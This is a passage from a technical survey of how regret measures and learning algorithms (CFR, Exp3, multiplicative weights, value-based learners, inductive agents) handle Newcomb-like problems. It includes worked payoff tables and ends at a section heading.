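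In the counterexample, a player can quit or continue at either of two information sets. A player who continues may later have to choose between left and right without remembering which of the two came first. CFR starts by mixing left and right equally. The payoffs across the possible histories cancel out, so neither direction ever accumulates regret and the mix stays even. Given that mix, quitting is best at both earlier information sets, so CFR never changes its strategy. The player would earn more by quitting at one, continuing at the other and always going right, so average regret never falls.

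*Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (2016) contains a game in which strategies with no counterfactual regret can leave a player arbitrarily far below the payoff they could have guaranteed.

Lanctot and colleagues extend the guarantee to some forgetful players. It holds if the positions a player confuses are sufficiently alike, as in a dice version of poker where players forget their first roll but remember the total of both rolls. They assume throughout that no player reaches the same information set twice in one game, but a simulated chooser does.

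The definition of counterfactual regret becomes unclear when a path can visit an information set more than once. It supposes that the player has tried to reach the information set, and Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, ask whether that means reaching it "once, or multiple times?" In the simulation tree, the box is full at the real choice if the simulated chooser one-boxed and empty if not. The weight w_t ignores the player's own contribution to reaching a position, so the full-box and empty-box positions both get a weight of 1, although no path can include both.

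Tewolde and colleagues therefore drop counterfactual values but keep regret matching. To value an action, they calculate the expected payoff of taking it at one position in the information set while following the current strategy everywhere else. They do this for each position, weight the results by the probability that the current strategy reaches that position, and add them up. By this measure, one-boxing in the simulation tree is worth $999,000 more than two-boxing, whatever the current p. Regret matching that starts from an even mix therefore switches to one-boxing after one round. In the tree where the predictor is a separate player, it switches to two-boxing just as quickly.

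They tested this method on 61 problems, some of which represent a developer who tests an AI system in simulation before deploying it. Regret matching typically found CDT-style equilibria much faster than ordinary gradient descent, often by orders of magnitude. In 70.5 percent of the problems, one variant of regret matching matched the best payoff found by any tested method, compared with 44.3 percent for gradient descent. These results do not restore the lost guarantee about total regret.

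### Acting on or against an inclination

Work on bandit problems brings counterfactuals into the study of regret in another way. In these problems, a learner repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payout rates and sees only what the chosen machine pays. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), consider cases in which a hidden factor, or confounder, influences both what a person is inclined to choose and what each choice would pay. Newcomb's problem fits this description if the predictor has detected some trait that also inclines people towards one box or two.

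In their example, a casino has two machines, M1 and M2. It has discovered that a gambler's choice depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking, each of which is true half the time. It sets the chances of winning accordingly:

| Situation | Gambler's inclination | Chance of winning there | Chance on the other machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, no blinking | M1 | 10% | 50% |
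| Sober, blinking | M2 | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk, no blinking | M2 | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk, blinking | M1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 15 percent of the time. The law requires a win rate of at least 30 percent, but an inspector who assigns people to machines at random finds exactly 30 percent on each and approves the casino. Standard bandit algorithms do no better than random assignment, because neither machine is better than the other on average.

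The remedy is to treat the inclination as information. Bareinboim and colleagues' regret decision criterion selects the act a that maximises

E[payoff if one did a, given that one was inclined to do x].

Someone inclined towards M1 wins 15 percent of the time on M1 but would win 45 percent of the time on M2, and the reverse holds for someone inclined towards M2. Under the criterion, gamblers should therefore always go against their inclination. The ordinary gambler's swap regret is 0.30 wins per round, the gain from exchanging the two machines. External regret is only 0.15, because always playing the same machine would have won 30 percent of the time.

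Bareinboim and colleagues proposed estimating the payoff of an act that people were not inclined to choose by interrupting them just before they act, recording what they were about to do, and then randomising what they do. They also adapted Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm that chooses each option with the probability that it is the best. In simulations of 1,000 rounds, averaged over 1,000 repetitions, they measured regret against a player who could see both the gambler's drunkenness and the lights. Ordinary Thompson sampling had a total regret of 150.47. Treating the inclination as an extra observation reduced this to 11.03, and also starting from the known results of following one's inclination reduced it to 0.94. In a second set of payouts, where M1 looked better among people choosing freely but M2 did in a randomised trial, the three figures were 83.56, 13.39 and 4.71.

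In Newcomb's problem, the same criterion recommends two-boxing. The agent's inclination changes the probability that the opaque box is full, but taking the second box adds $1,000 whether or not it is.

The criterion makes the same comparisons as the test for a ratifiable choice, but it assumes an inclination toward a choice instead of certainty about it. It does not check whether its recommendation would still look good once adopted. Under the criterion, Johnny, who fears that pressing his button would show him to be a psychopath, should press it if he is inclined not to and refrain if he is inclined to press. This makes sense if his inclination carries all the evidence about his mental health, just as the gambler's inclination carries all the evidence about the machines. If following the advice would itself be evidence of psychopathy, the criterion ignores that evidence.

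The payoffs also depend on whether Newcomb's predictor responds to the inclination or to the final choice. A person who is inclined to one-box but follows the criterion and takes both boxes averages $901,000 if the predictor reads inclinations with 90 percent accuracy, and $101,000 if it foresees final choices with the same accuracy. Two-boxing still adds $1,000 to whatever is in the opaque box, but the proposed experiment would no longer reveal this. If the predictor can foresee even the result of the randomisation, people assigned to one box will average $900,000 and people assigned to both $101,000, whatever their inclinations. A learner that took those averages as its estimates would one-box.

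## Policy regret and the predictor's response

External, swap and counterfactual regret all keep the predictor's moves as they were. To compute policy regret, one replays the rounds from the beginning with different choices and lets the environment respond to them. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define it beside external regret. Let u_t(a_1, …, a_t) be the payoff in round t, which may depend on everything the learner has chosen so far. In terms of payoffs, the two measures are

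external regret = max over a of [u_1(a) + u_2(a_1, a) + … + u_T(a_1, …, a_{T−1}, a)] − what the learner earned

policy regret = max over a of [u_1(a) + u_2(a, a) + … + u_T(a, …, a)] − what the learner earned.

The first formula changes one choice at a time and keeps the earlier ones fixed, while the second changes them all. If the learner's past choices don't affect the environment, the two formulas are equal.

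If the environment reacts, external regret becomes hard to interpret. Its comparator earns what a player would get by secretly playing action a while the environment reacted to the learner's choices. Arora and colleagues call this "not a feasible situation" and see no reason to use it as a baseline. They also point out that a learner can reduce its external regret either by earning more or by making the comparator earn less. If some action always makes the environment give zero reward for every option in the next round, a learner that repeats it has almost no regret, but it is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

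### Predictors that read the record

The record-reading predictor fills the opaque box whenever the learner one-boxed in the previous round. A steady two-boxer fits the description above, since it keeps the box empty for both itself and the comparator. It earns $1,000 a round and has no external regret. But if it had one-boxed throughout, it would have earned $1,000,000 a round, ignoring the first round, so its policy regret is $999,000 a round. A steady one-boxer has an external regret of $1,000 a round and no policy regret. A learner that one-boxes in a fraction f of the rounds has an average external regret of $1,000 × f a round and an average policy regret of $999,000 × (1 − f).

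A follower of CDT who cares about later rounds also one-boxes here until the last one, so this result does not separate one-boxers from two-boxers. Policy regret adds up causal effects across rounds, so a two-boxer can accept it here without changing their view. A follower of CDT does slightly better than the constant comparator by taking both boxes in the final round. Arora and colleagues also consider comparators that may switch options a limited number of times. If the comparator may switch once, a steady one-boxer's total policy regret is $1,000, however many rounds there are.

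No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every environment, because an environment with a long memory can reduce the payoffs in all later rounds based on the first choice. For example, a predictor might fill the box in all later rounds only if the learner one-boxed in round 1. A learner that two-boxed in round 1 then has a policy regret of at least $999,000 in every later round, whatever it does. One-boxing in round 1 would be just as costly if the predictor had the opposite rule, and the learner cannot tell in advance which rule it faces.

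Arora and colleagues offer a remedy for environments where payoffs depend on only a fixed number of past rounds. The learner divides the rounds into batches and repeats one option throughout each batch. It gives the average payoff to an ordinary bandit algorithm, which treats each batch as a single round. Suppose each batch has 100 rounds and the predictor looks back one round. A one-boxing batch averages at least $990,000, because the opaque box can be empty only in the first round, and a two-boxing batch averages at most $11,000. The bandit algorithm minimises only external regret, but applying it to batches leads it to one-box.

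The batches slow learning. If the ordinary algorithm's total regret grows like √T, the total policy regret of the batched version grows like T^(2/3). Later work, which *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) summarises, showed that no bandit algorithm can improve on this rate in general.

### One round with a strategy-reading predictor

To find a case that does divide the two camps, one has to remove the later rounds. Suppose the learner plays once, and a strategy-reading predictor fills the box with probability p, the learner's own probability of one-boxing. The learner's expected payoff is again $1,000 + $999,000 × p, and the best it could have had is $1,000,000, at p = 1. The two regrets are therefore

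regret with the boxes fixed = $1,000 × p

regret with the predictor responding = $999,000 × (1 − p).

| Probability of one-boxing | Expected payoff | Regret, boxes fixed | Regret, predictor responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $0 | $999,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,500 | $500 | $499,500 |
| 0.9 | $900,100 | $900 | $99,900 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

Reducing the first regret by $1 raises the second by $999. If the learner meets this predictor repeatedly, at least one of its two average regrets must stay above zero.

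The second figure fits a definition in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024), where the opponent responds to the learner's current policy as well as its earlier ones. The paper compares the learner to the leader in a Stackelberg game, who announces a strategy before the followers choose theirs.

Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, prove that a similar conflict can occur in spam filtering. In each round an operator commits to a filter, and the sender of an email then alters it slightly to get it through. In their example the operator has two filters, here called A and B, with these error rates:

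| Filter in use | Emails altered to pass A | Emails altered to pass B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 90% |
| B | 5% | 25% |

Filter B makes fewer errors in both columns, just as two-boxing pays more whatever the box contains. But senders respond to the filter in use, so the error rate is 20 percent under A and 25 percent under B. If the operator uses A in a share q of the rounds, average external regret is 0.15 × q. Average Stackelberg regret, Chen and colleagues' term for regret that allows for the senders' response, is 0.05 × (1 − q). Again, no sequence of choices can bring both regrets to zero.

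A causal decision theorist would choose filter A because the operator's choice causes the senders' alterations, and would set p = 1 for the same reason if able to. So the camps disagree about the one-round case only if the chooser controls the act but not p.

Policy regret is defined for a given payoff function, so the definition doesn't determine which of these the chooser controls. In Arora and colleagues' notation, the payoff in round t depends on the current choice as well as the earlier ones. Someone describing a perfect choice-tracking predictor could therefore write that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000 in every round. Earlier choices then don't affect the payoff, so the two formulas agree, and even external regret comes to $999,000 for a two-boxer. If one instead treats the predictor's move as a separate fact and holds it fixed, the two-boxer's external regret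 is zero. A follower of EDT can accept the first payoff function. A follower of CDT will reply that it gives the payoff that accompanies each choice rather than the payoff the choice causes.

### A threshold at one half

Suppose instead that the predictor fills the box when p is above one half and leaves it empty otherwise. The predictor in Neal's example of two groups, who one-box with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, could follow this rule. When p is above one half, the learner always gets the million, plus $1,000 whenever it two-boxes, so its expected payoff is $1,000,000 + $1,000 × (1 − p). When p is at or below one half, its expected payoff is $1,000 × (1 − p).

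| Probability of one-boxing | Expected payoff | Policy regret against the better pure option | Policy regret against all probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $999,000 | $999,500 |
| 0.5 | $500 | $999,500 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.51 | $1,000,490 | −$490 | $10 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $500 |

A learner that one-boxes with probability p = 0.51 does better than either pure option. It would do better still with p = 0.501, but no value of p is best, since the payoff approaches $1,000,500 as p falls towards one half and drops sharply when p reaches it. The last column measures regret against the $1,000,500 limit.

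The choice of comparators therefore matters as much as the predictor's response. A steady one-boxer has no policy regret if the comparators are only the two pure options, but $500 a round if they include every probability of one-boxing. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's definition allows any set of policies as comparators, though their main guarantees are for deterministic policies. With the earlier predictor, which fills the box with probability p, the choice makes no difference because p = 1 is best in either case.

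The two kinds of regret also conflict less here. As p falls from 1 to just above one half, external regret falls from $1,000 to about $500, and policy regret against all probabilities falls from $500 to almost nothing. They conflict only at the threshold, where reducing p slightly further costs the learner $1,000,000.

Some guarantees for policy regret exclude such jumps. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* assumes that the opponent's response varies smoothly with the learner's policy. This holds for a predictor that fills the box with probability p but not for one that uses a threshold. Under this assumption, the paper's algorithm has total policy regret that grows only about as fast as √T, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better. The algorithm keeps each policy for a stretch of rounds to observe how the opponent responds, and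 drops the policy once the data contradict the model it was based on.

### When the two regrets conflict and when they agree

The 2018 paper shows that a learner can have no policy regret and still have external regret, so policy regret is not the stricter standard. In the appendix version of the paper's example, a learner chooses between options 0 and 1. If it played 1 in each of the previous two rounds, playing 1 again gives a reward of 1/2 and playing 0 gives a reward of 1. Otherwise, both options give 0.

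| Play | Average earnings | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, repeated | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

No other way of playing avoids both regrets. Let A be the share of rounds in which the learner plays 1 for at least the third time in a row. Option 0 would have paid 1/2 more in each of these rounds, so average external regret is A/2. Each payoff of 1 is followed by two rounds that pay nothing, so the learner's average earnings are at most A/2 + (1 − A)/3. Playing 1 throughout earns an average of 1/2, so average policy regret is at least (1 − A)/6. For both regrets to vanish, A would have to tend to 0 for external regret and to 1 for policy regret.

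A learner without external regret can earn 1/3 a round here by repeating 1, 1, 0, so Arora and colleagues overstate the case when they say it must earn almost nothing, but their theorem needs only that such a learner earns less than 1/2. The paper's main text describes slightly different payoffs that also reward runs of 0. The theorem fails with those payoffs, because repeating 0, 0, 1, 1 earns 1/2 a round and has neither external nor policy regret. Newcomb's problem with a record-reading predictor is a simpler example of the same conflict, since the external regret, $1,000 × f, and the policy regret, $999,000 × (1 − f), cannot both be zero.

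The environment in this example pursues no goal. Arora and colleagues argue that a real opponent usually tries to earn something for itself, and they prove that the conflict disappears if both players use *stable* algorithms without external regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the last few moves in its history would barely change its probabilities. Multiplicative weights qualifies because its probabilities shift by at most about 1/√T in a round. If a learner had played differently for ten rounds, a stable opponent would have done nearly the same as before. Accounting for the opponent's response therefore changes the learner's regret little, so a learner without external regret has no policy regret either.

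This seems to help two-boxers, whose external regret is always zero. However, the theorem uses a weaker comparator than the 2012 definition, one that replaces only the learner's last m choices and keeps the earlier ones. The two definitions agree if the opponent remembers no more than those m rounds, but a multiplicative-weights predictor uses the entire record.

The difference is large in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor runs multiplicative weights for 10,000 rounds, scores 1 for each correct forecast, and uses the standard learning rate for that many rounds, about 0.024. If the player always two-boxes, the predictor fills the box half the time at first but soon learns to leave it empty, and the player averages about $4,000 a round.

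| Comparison | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|
| Two-boxing throughout | about $4,000 |
| One-boxing for only the last ten choices, evaluated at each round | about $3,900 |
| One-boxing from the first round | about $997,000 |

The two-boxer has no policy regret under the short-memory definition with m = 10, because ten rounds of one-boxing after thousands of rounds of two-boxing would hardly have changed the forecast. Its policy regret under the original definition is about $993,000 a round, because the predictor would have learned to fill the box for a steady one-boxer. The stability theorem is correct, but it does not show that two-boxing is a good policy against a predictor with a long memory.

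The short-memory comparator also allows other poor outcomes. Arora and colleagues define a *policy equilibrium* as the long-run play of two players who have no policy regret of this kind. They prove that every coarse correlated equilibrium is also a policy equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma this includes mutual defection, so players can avoid this kind of policy regret and still never cooperate.

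### Holding strategies fixed instead of moves

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, object that a change in an early round may alter an opponent's play long after m rounds have passed. They also think the stability condition leaves opponents too little ability to react. Their alternative, *Repeated Policy Regret*, holds each opponent's strategy (the rule that turns a history into choice probabilities) fixed and recalculates the whole game from the first round with a different strategy for the learner. This comparator strategy can also react to events and change over time.

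Their main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Two players who eliminate external regret eventually defect almost always and get 0.2 a round. Two players who use tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, get 0.6. But each has an external regret of 0.4 a round, since defecting against a cooperator would have earned 1.

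Repeated Policy Regret accounts for the retaliation. Before the last round, cooperating is better whatever the player does next. If the player will cooperate in the next round, cooperating now scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 over the two rounds, and defecting now scores 1 + 0 = 1. If the player will defect in the next round, cooperating now scores 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, and defecting now scores 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. Only defecting in the last round raises the total, by 0.4, so average regret tends to zero. A steady one-boxer facing a record-reading predictor is in the same position and could gain only $1,000, by two-boxing in the last round.

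The measure does not favour cooperation in itself. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat has a regret of about 0.4 per round, but one who always defects against another unconditional defector has none, because nothing the player does would change the opponent's behaviour. In Newcomb's problem, it favours one-boxing only to the extent that the predictor's rule rewards one-boxing.

Liu and colleagues prove that a learner cannot guarantee vanishing average regret of this kind without restrictions on both the comparator and the opponent. The comparator's strategy must change slowly. Otherwise, an opponent could set a coin in each round to whichever side the learner is less likely to guess. The learner would be wrong at least half the time, while an unrestricted comparator would guess every side correctly. The comparator must also have an imperfect memory, since it could otherwise use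 the length of the history as a clock and guess every side correctly with a strategy that never changes. The opponent's memory must be imperfect too, or one early choice could determine its behaviour forever.

Liu and colleagues' first positive result requires the opponent's memory to fade exponentially. The further back an event lies, the less it may change the ratio between the opponent's choice probabilities under different histories. If the comparators also change slowly, average regret can tend to zero, although the method assumes that a hard optimisation problem can be solved. They offer a more practical algorithm for opponents who also change their strategies slowly.

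The fading-memory condition excludes tit-for-tat, because one different move in the last round changes its probability of cooperating from 0 to 1. It also excludes a predictor that copies the learner's last choice with certainty, but a predictor that sometimes errs in both directions can satisfy it. Liu and colleagues' general guarantees do not cover opponents that violate the condition, though a learner may still do well against a particular one.

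### Stable and optimal predictions

The same division arises in forecasts that influence what they predict. A forecast of heavy traffic, for instance, may persuade drivers to avoid the road. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) distinguish two desirable properties of predictive models in this setting. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would fit the data it brings about better than it does. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that it would itself bring about. Neither property implies the other.

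If we treat p as the model and the predictor's filling of the box as the data, two-boxing is stable and one-boxing is optimal. An optimal model never has higher error than a stable one, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a family of problems in which the stable model's excess error has no upper limit.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) show that if a learner uses a series of models and then picks one at random, the resulting mixture falls short of stability by at most the learner's average external regret. A learner whose average external regret goes to zero therefore approaches stability, however the data respond to its models. In Newcomb's problem, a stable mixture must two-box almost always.

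Farina and Perdomo also repeat an example in which a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is above one half and 1 otherwise. The optimal prediction is exactly one half, with a squared error of 1/4. No single prediction is stable, because predicting 0 makes the outcome 1, and predicting 1 makes it 0. A forecaster who refits the model to the latest outcome therefore alternates between 0 and 1 and is completely wrong every time. But a forecaster who alternates between one half and a number just above it sees each outcome half the time. No fixed prediction would have done noticeably better on those outcomes, so this mixture is almost stable, and its error is close to the optimal 1/4. Stability and optimality can therefore nearly coincide, whereas they are as far apart as the payoffs allow when a strategy-reading predictor fills Newcomb's box with probability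 p.

Stability is easier to confirm than optimality, because a forecaster can check it with data from the current model. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) notes that those data generally can't be used to determine how another model would perform after its release. A learner that has always two-boxed has the same difficulty. It has seen how the predictor treats two-boxers, but it must either know the predictor's rule or try one-boxing to find out what one-boxers receive.

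## What learning algorithms choose against a predictor

A learner that has always two-boxed can try one-boxing occasionally, but the payoff it observes depends on the predictor. A choice-tracking predictor usually foresees the experiment and fills the opaque box. A strategy-reading predictor might know only that the learner one-boxes in 1 percent of rounds. If it fills the box with that probability, the learner nearly always gets nothing when it one-boxes, although a learner that always one-boxed would get the million every time.

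The option an algorithm comes to prefer also depends on the feedback it receives. The table shows the preferred option for two standard algorithms when they treat each round separately. Multiplicative weights uses full-information feedback, and Exp3 is its counterpart for bandit feedback. R is the accuracy of the choice-tracking predictor.

| Predictor | Multiplicative weights (full information) | Exp3 (bandit feedback) |
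|---|---|---|
| Record-reading | Two-boxing | Two-boxing |
| Strategy-reading | Two-boxing | Two-boxing |
| Choice-tracking | Two-boxing | One-boxing if R is above 0.5005 |

Multiplicative weights uses the payoffs both options would have given with the contents of the boxes held fixed. Two-boxing always pays $1,000 more by that comparison, so the algorithm learns to two-box whatever kind of predictor it faces. Exp3 uses only the payoff of the option it took.

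### Estimating payoffs from the option taken

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire invented Exp3 in 2001, according to *Adversarial bandits and the Exp3 algorithm* (2013). It runs multiplicative weights on estimated payoffs. Let p_t(a) be the learner's probability of taking option a in round t, and x_t(a) what the option pays. Then

estimate for a = x_t(a) / p_t(a) if the learner took a, and 0 if it did not.

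Dividing by the probability makes up for the rounds in which the learner saw nothing. If an option comes up one time in ten, its payoff counts tenfold when it does. On average, the estimate equals

p_t(a) × [average payoff of a when the learner takes a] / p_t(a),

which is just the average payoff of a when the learner takes it.

Exp3's estimates for an option average to its payoff in the rounds when the learner draws it. The proof that Exp3 has low external regret requires the average payoff the option would have had over all rounds, including those when the learner drew the other option. These averages are equal if the environment sets the payoffs without access to the draw, as it does with record-reading and strategy-reading predictors. If a strategy-reading predictor fills the box with probability p, the estimates average p × $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 more for two-boxing, so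 Exp3 moves to two-boxing. It moves slowly because the estimates are very noisy. When the box is full and the learner is equally likely to choose either option, each estimate is either zero or about $2,000,000, and the learner must detect a difference of $1,000.

A choice-tracking predictor breaks the condition, because the contents of the box are correlated with the draw. The estimates then average

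one-boxing: R × $1,000,000

two-boxing: $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000,

whatever the learner's probabilities. These are the values that EDT assigns, so Exp3 comes to prefer one-boxing when R is above 0.5005.

Suppose R is 0.9 and the learner chooses each option with equal probability. The box is full in half of the rounds, so with its contents held fixed, constant one-boxing would have averaged $500,000 and constant two-boxing $501,000. Exp3's estimates average $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. Although Exp3 is designed to eliminate external regret, these estimates lead it to one-box in almost every round, which gives it an external regret close to $1,000 a round, the largest possible. It also earns about $900,000 a round, while multiplicative weights, which is given the payoffs of both options, ends up with about $101,000.

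Exp3 one-boxes here only because it does not use the rules of the problem. A bandit learner that inferred the contents of the opaque box from its payoff, and credited two-boxing with $1,000 more than one-boxing, would behave like multiplicative weights.

Many simpler learners also rely on the payoffs that followed each option. According to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect, animals repeat whatever has brought them satisfaction in similar situations. Oesterheld's *Doing what has worked well in the past* (2018) shows that following this rule through a series of Newcomb-like problems results in EDT. The average payoff after an act estimates the expected payoff given that act, which is what EDT maximises.

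An earlier experiment illustrates the result. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a story about an underwater robot that must decide whether to repair an oil leak while a human maintenance worker in a one-person submarine faces the same decision elsewhere. The robot's costs are:

| Robot's choice | Forecast: human repairs | Forecast: human does not repair |
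|---|---|---|
| Repair | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Do not repair | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Not repairing costs the robot 1,000 less than repairing whatever the other party does, so it corresponds to two-boxing. But the other party's behaviour matches the robot's with a fixed probability c, so the robot's expected cost is 4,000 − 2,000 × c if it repairs and 1,000 + 2,000 × c if it does not. Repairing therefore has the lower expected cost when c is above 0.75.

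Meyer and colleagues tested two learners for 10,000 rounds and averaged the results over 50 runs. One learner used SARSA, a standard reinforcement learning method, and the other averaged past payoffs. Both learned to repair when c was well above 0.75 and not to repair when it was well below. Near 0.75, the SARSA learner chose roughly at random. The experiment confirms that these algorithms find the act with the higher average payoff, but the payoffs already reflected the correlation between the robot's act and the other party's.

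### Newcomblike decision processes

Bell and colleagues study environments that respond to the learner's probabilities instead. Their *Newcomblike decision process* modifies the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. In the standard model, the probabilities of each reward and next state depend only on the current state and the action. In a Newcomblike decision process, they can also depend directly on the learner's policy, meaning its probability of taking each action in each state.

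The motivating example is a self-driving car. Suppose its makers compare careful with aggressive driving by choosing a style at random each morning. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same way every day, and careful driving appears to reduce accidents while making journeys slightly longer. But once many such cars are on the road and known to be careful, other drivers cut in front of them, which slows their journeys and removes some of the safety benefit. The random trial measured the effect of driving carefully on a particular day, but not the effect of a policy of careful driving.

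Newcomb's problem becomes a process with a single state. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor fills the box with probability p, the learner's probability of one-boxing, and the rewards are:

| Choice | Box empty | Box full |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 0 | 10 |
| Two-boxing | 5 | 15 |

One-boxing is worth 10 × p on average and two-boxing 5 + 10 × p. The learner's expected reward is

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,

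so the best policy is always to one-box, although two-boxing is worth 5 more at every value of p.

Bell and colleagues consider *value-based* learners, which estimate each action's value and choose actions according to those estimates. An ε-greedy learner nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate, but tries another with a small probability ε. A softmax learner gives every action some probability, and gives more to actions with higher estimates. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the estimates affect the choice. Lowering it over time brings the learner closer to always taking the action with the highest estimate.

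Their main theorem is that if the learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one, meaning that every action it takes is optimal given that policy. The theorem assumes that the learner eventually takes only actions whose estimated values are at or very near the maximum, and that these estimates become accurate if the policy converges. Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA, which are standard ways of updating the estimates, meet the accuracy requirement if the learner keeps exploring, its learning rates are suitable, and the environment varies continuously with its policy.

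To see why the theorem holds, suppose a learner settled on one-boxing. The box would almost always be full, so one-boxing would pay about 10 and the occasional round of two-boxing about 15. A learner with accurate estimates would detect the difference and abandon one-boxing. If the learner settled on two-boxing, the occasional round of one-boxing would pay about 0 instead of 5, so the learner would have no reason to change. Two-boxing is therefore the only ratifiable policy here, as it was in Joyce's test for a single decision.

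A learner that stops exploring, by contrast, can converge to one-boxing, but only because it lacks information about two-boxing. If it one-boxes from the start and never discovers what two-boxing pays, its estimates give it no reason to switch. Bell and colleagues therefore also define *weak ratifiability*, which compares only the actions a policy takes and which every deterministic policy satisfies.

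### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that a ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment responds continuously to the learner's policy, but a learner need not reach one. In the Death in Damascus problem, a person chooses between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo. Death has already gone to one of the cities, based on a forecast of the person's policy, and kills the person if they choose the same city. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2. An ε-greedy learner strongly favours one city at any given time, so it cannot converge to this policy and never settles.

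Softmax learners can mix more evenly. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version in which the person gets 10 for escaping Death, 5 for meeting him in Aleppo and 0 for meeting him in Damascus. Choosing Aleppo with probability 2/3 is both optimal and the only ratifiable policy, and gives an average reward of about 6.67. They did at least 20,000 runs for each rate of lowering the temperature, and counted a run as a success if the learner valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds. The learners reliably succeeded if the temperature fell slowly enough.

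Slow cooling does not always make a softmax learner's policy converge. Bell and colleagues prove this with the Repellor Problem, a three-action problem whose only ratifiable policy chooses each action with equal probability. When the learner's policy comes close to that one, the rewards push it away again, and it almost surely never converges.

Bell and colleagues also simulated a version of rock, paper, scissors in which the opponent draws its move from the learner's own probabilities. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In five plotted runs, ε-greedy learners kept switching between moves, spending longer on each one as time went on. Softmax learners did not appear to converge either, and the researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that they never do. Playing the same move every time would have been best, since every round would then be a draw. Mixing the moves equally is ratifiable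 but loses an average of 3 points a round.

The main theorem does not imply that every value-based learner ends up two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because a learner's behaviour can become regular even if its policy never converges. Suppose an ε-greedy learner values each option at its average past payoff and has one-boxed for so long that one-boxing's average is close to 10. It tries two-boxing for the first time and receives 15, because the predictor still expected one-boxing. Two-boxing now has the higher average, so the learner switches to it. The predictor reads the new policy and leaves the opaque box empty, so two-boxing yields only 5. After two such rounds, two-boxing's average is about 8.3, and the learner goes back to one-boxing.

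Each experiment therefore causes only a short spell of two-boxing. If the learner keeps experimenting, but ever more rarely, it can one-box with a frequency approaching 100 percent without its policy ever converging. Bell and colleagues' conditions on long-run frequencies allow this. They also allow permanent two-boxing. A learner that starts out two-boxing keeps doing so, because its occasional rounds of one-boxing almost always pay nothing. So a learner that averages payoffs can end up favoring either choice against the same strategy-reading predictor, depending on its history. Exp3 avoids this dependence because it compensates for how often it takes each option.

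Bell and colleagues suggest that a learner could instead estimate the value of whole policies. In their version of Newcomb's problem, a learner that tried several values of p and recorded the average reward under each would find that the average rises from 5 at p = 0 to 10 at p = 1, so it would choose p = 1.

### Learners that test promises

Oesterheld and colleagues replace regret with a criterion that does not refer to the reward an untaken option would have given. They call a learner that satisfies it a *boundedly rational inductive agent*. In each round, the agent takes an option and estimates the reward it will receive, on a scale from 0 to 1.

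The criterion has two parts. First, the agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. An agent could meet this requirement by estimating zero every time, so the second part requires it to take competing advice seriously.

The advice comes from a set of hypotheses, such as all those that a computer can evaluate within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent rejects the hypothesis in that round if the promised reward is higher than the agent's own estimate. If the agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must have evidence that the promises are false. This evidence comes from test rounds, in which the agent takes the recommended option. The hypothesis's record is the total reward in its test rounds minus the total it promised in them, and it must fall without limit as the rejections continue.

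Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all of its wealth if that is less.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and uses the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

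A hypothesis that promises too much loses wealth whenever it wins, and soon has too little left to win often. The allowances ensure that it eventually gets another chance. In one scheme, the hypothesis in position i on the list receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, but the combined allowance per round shrinks towards zero. All the allowances over the first 10,000 rounds add up to about 16. The agent's total overestimation cannot exceed that sum, so it averages at most about 0.0016 per round.

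### Why these agents one-box

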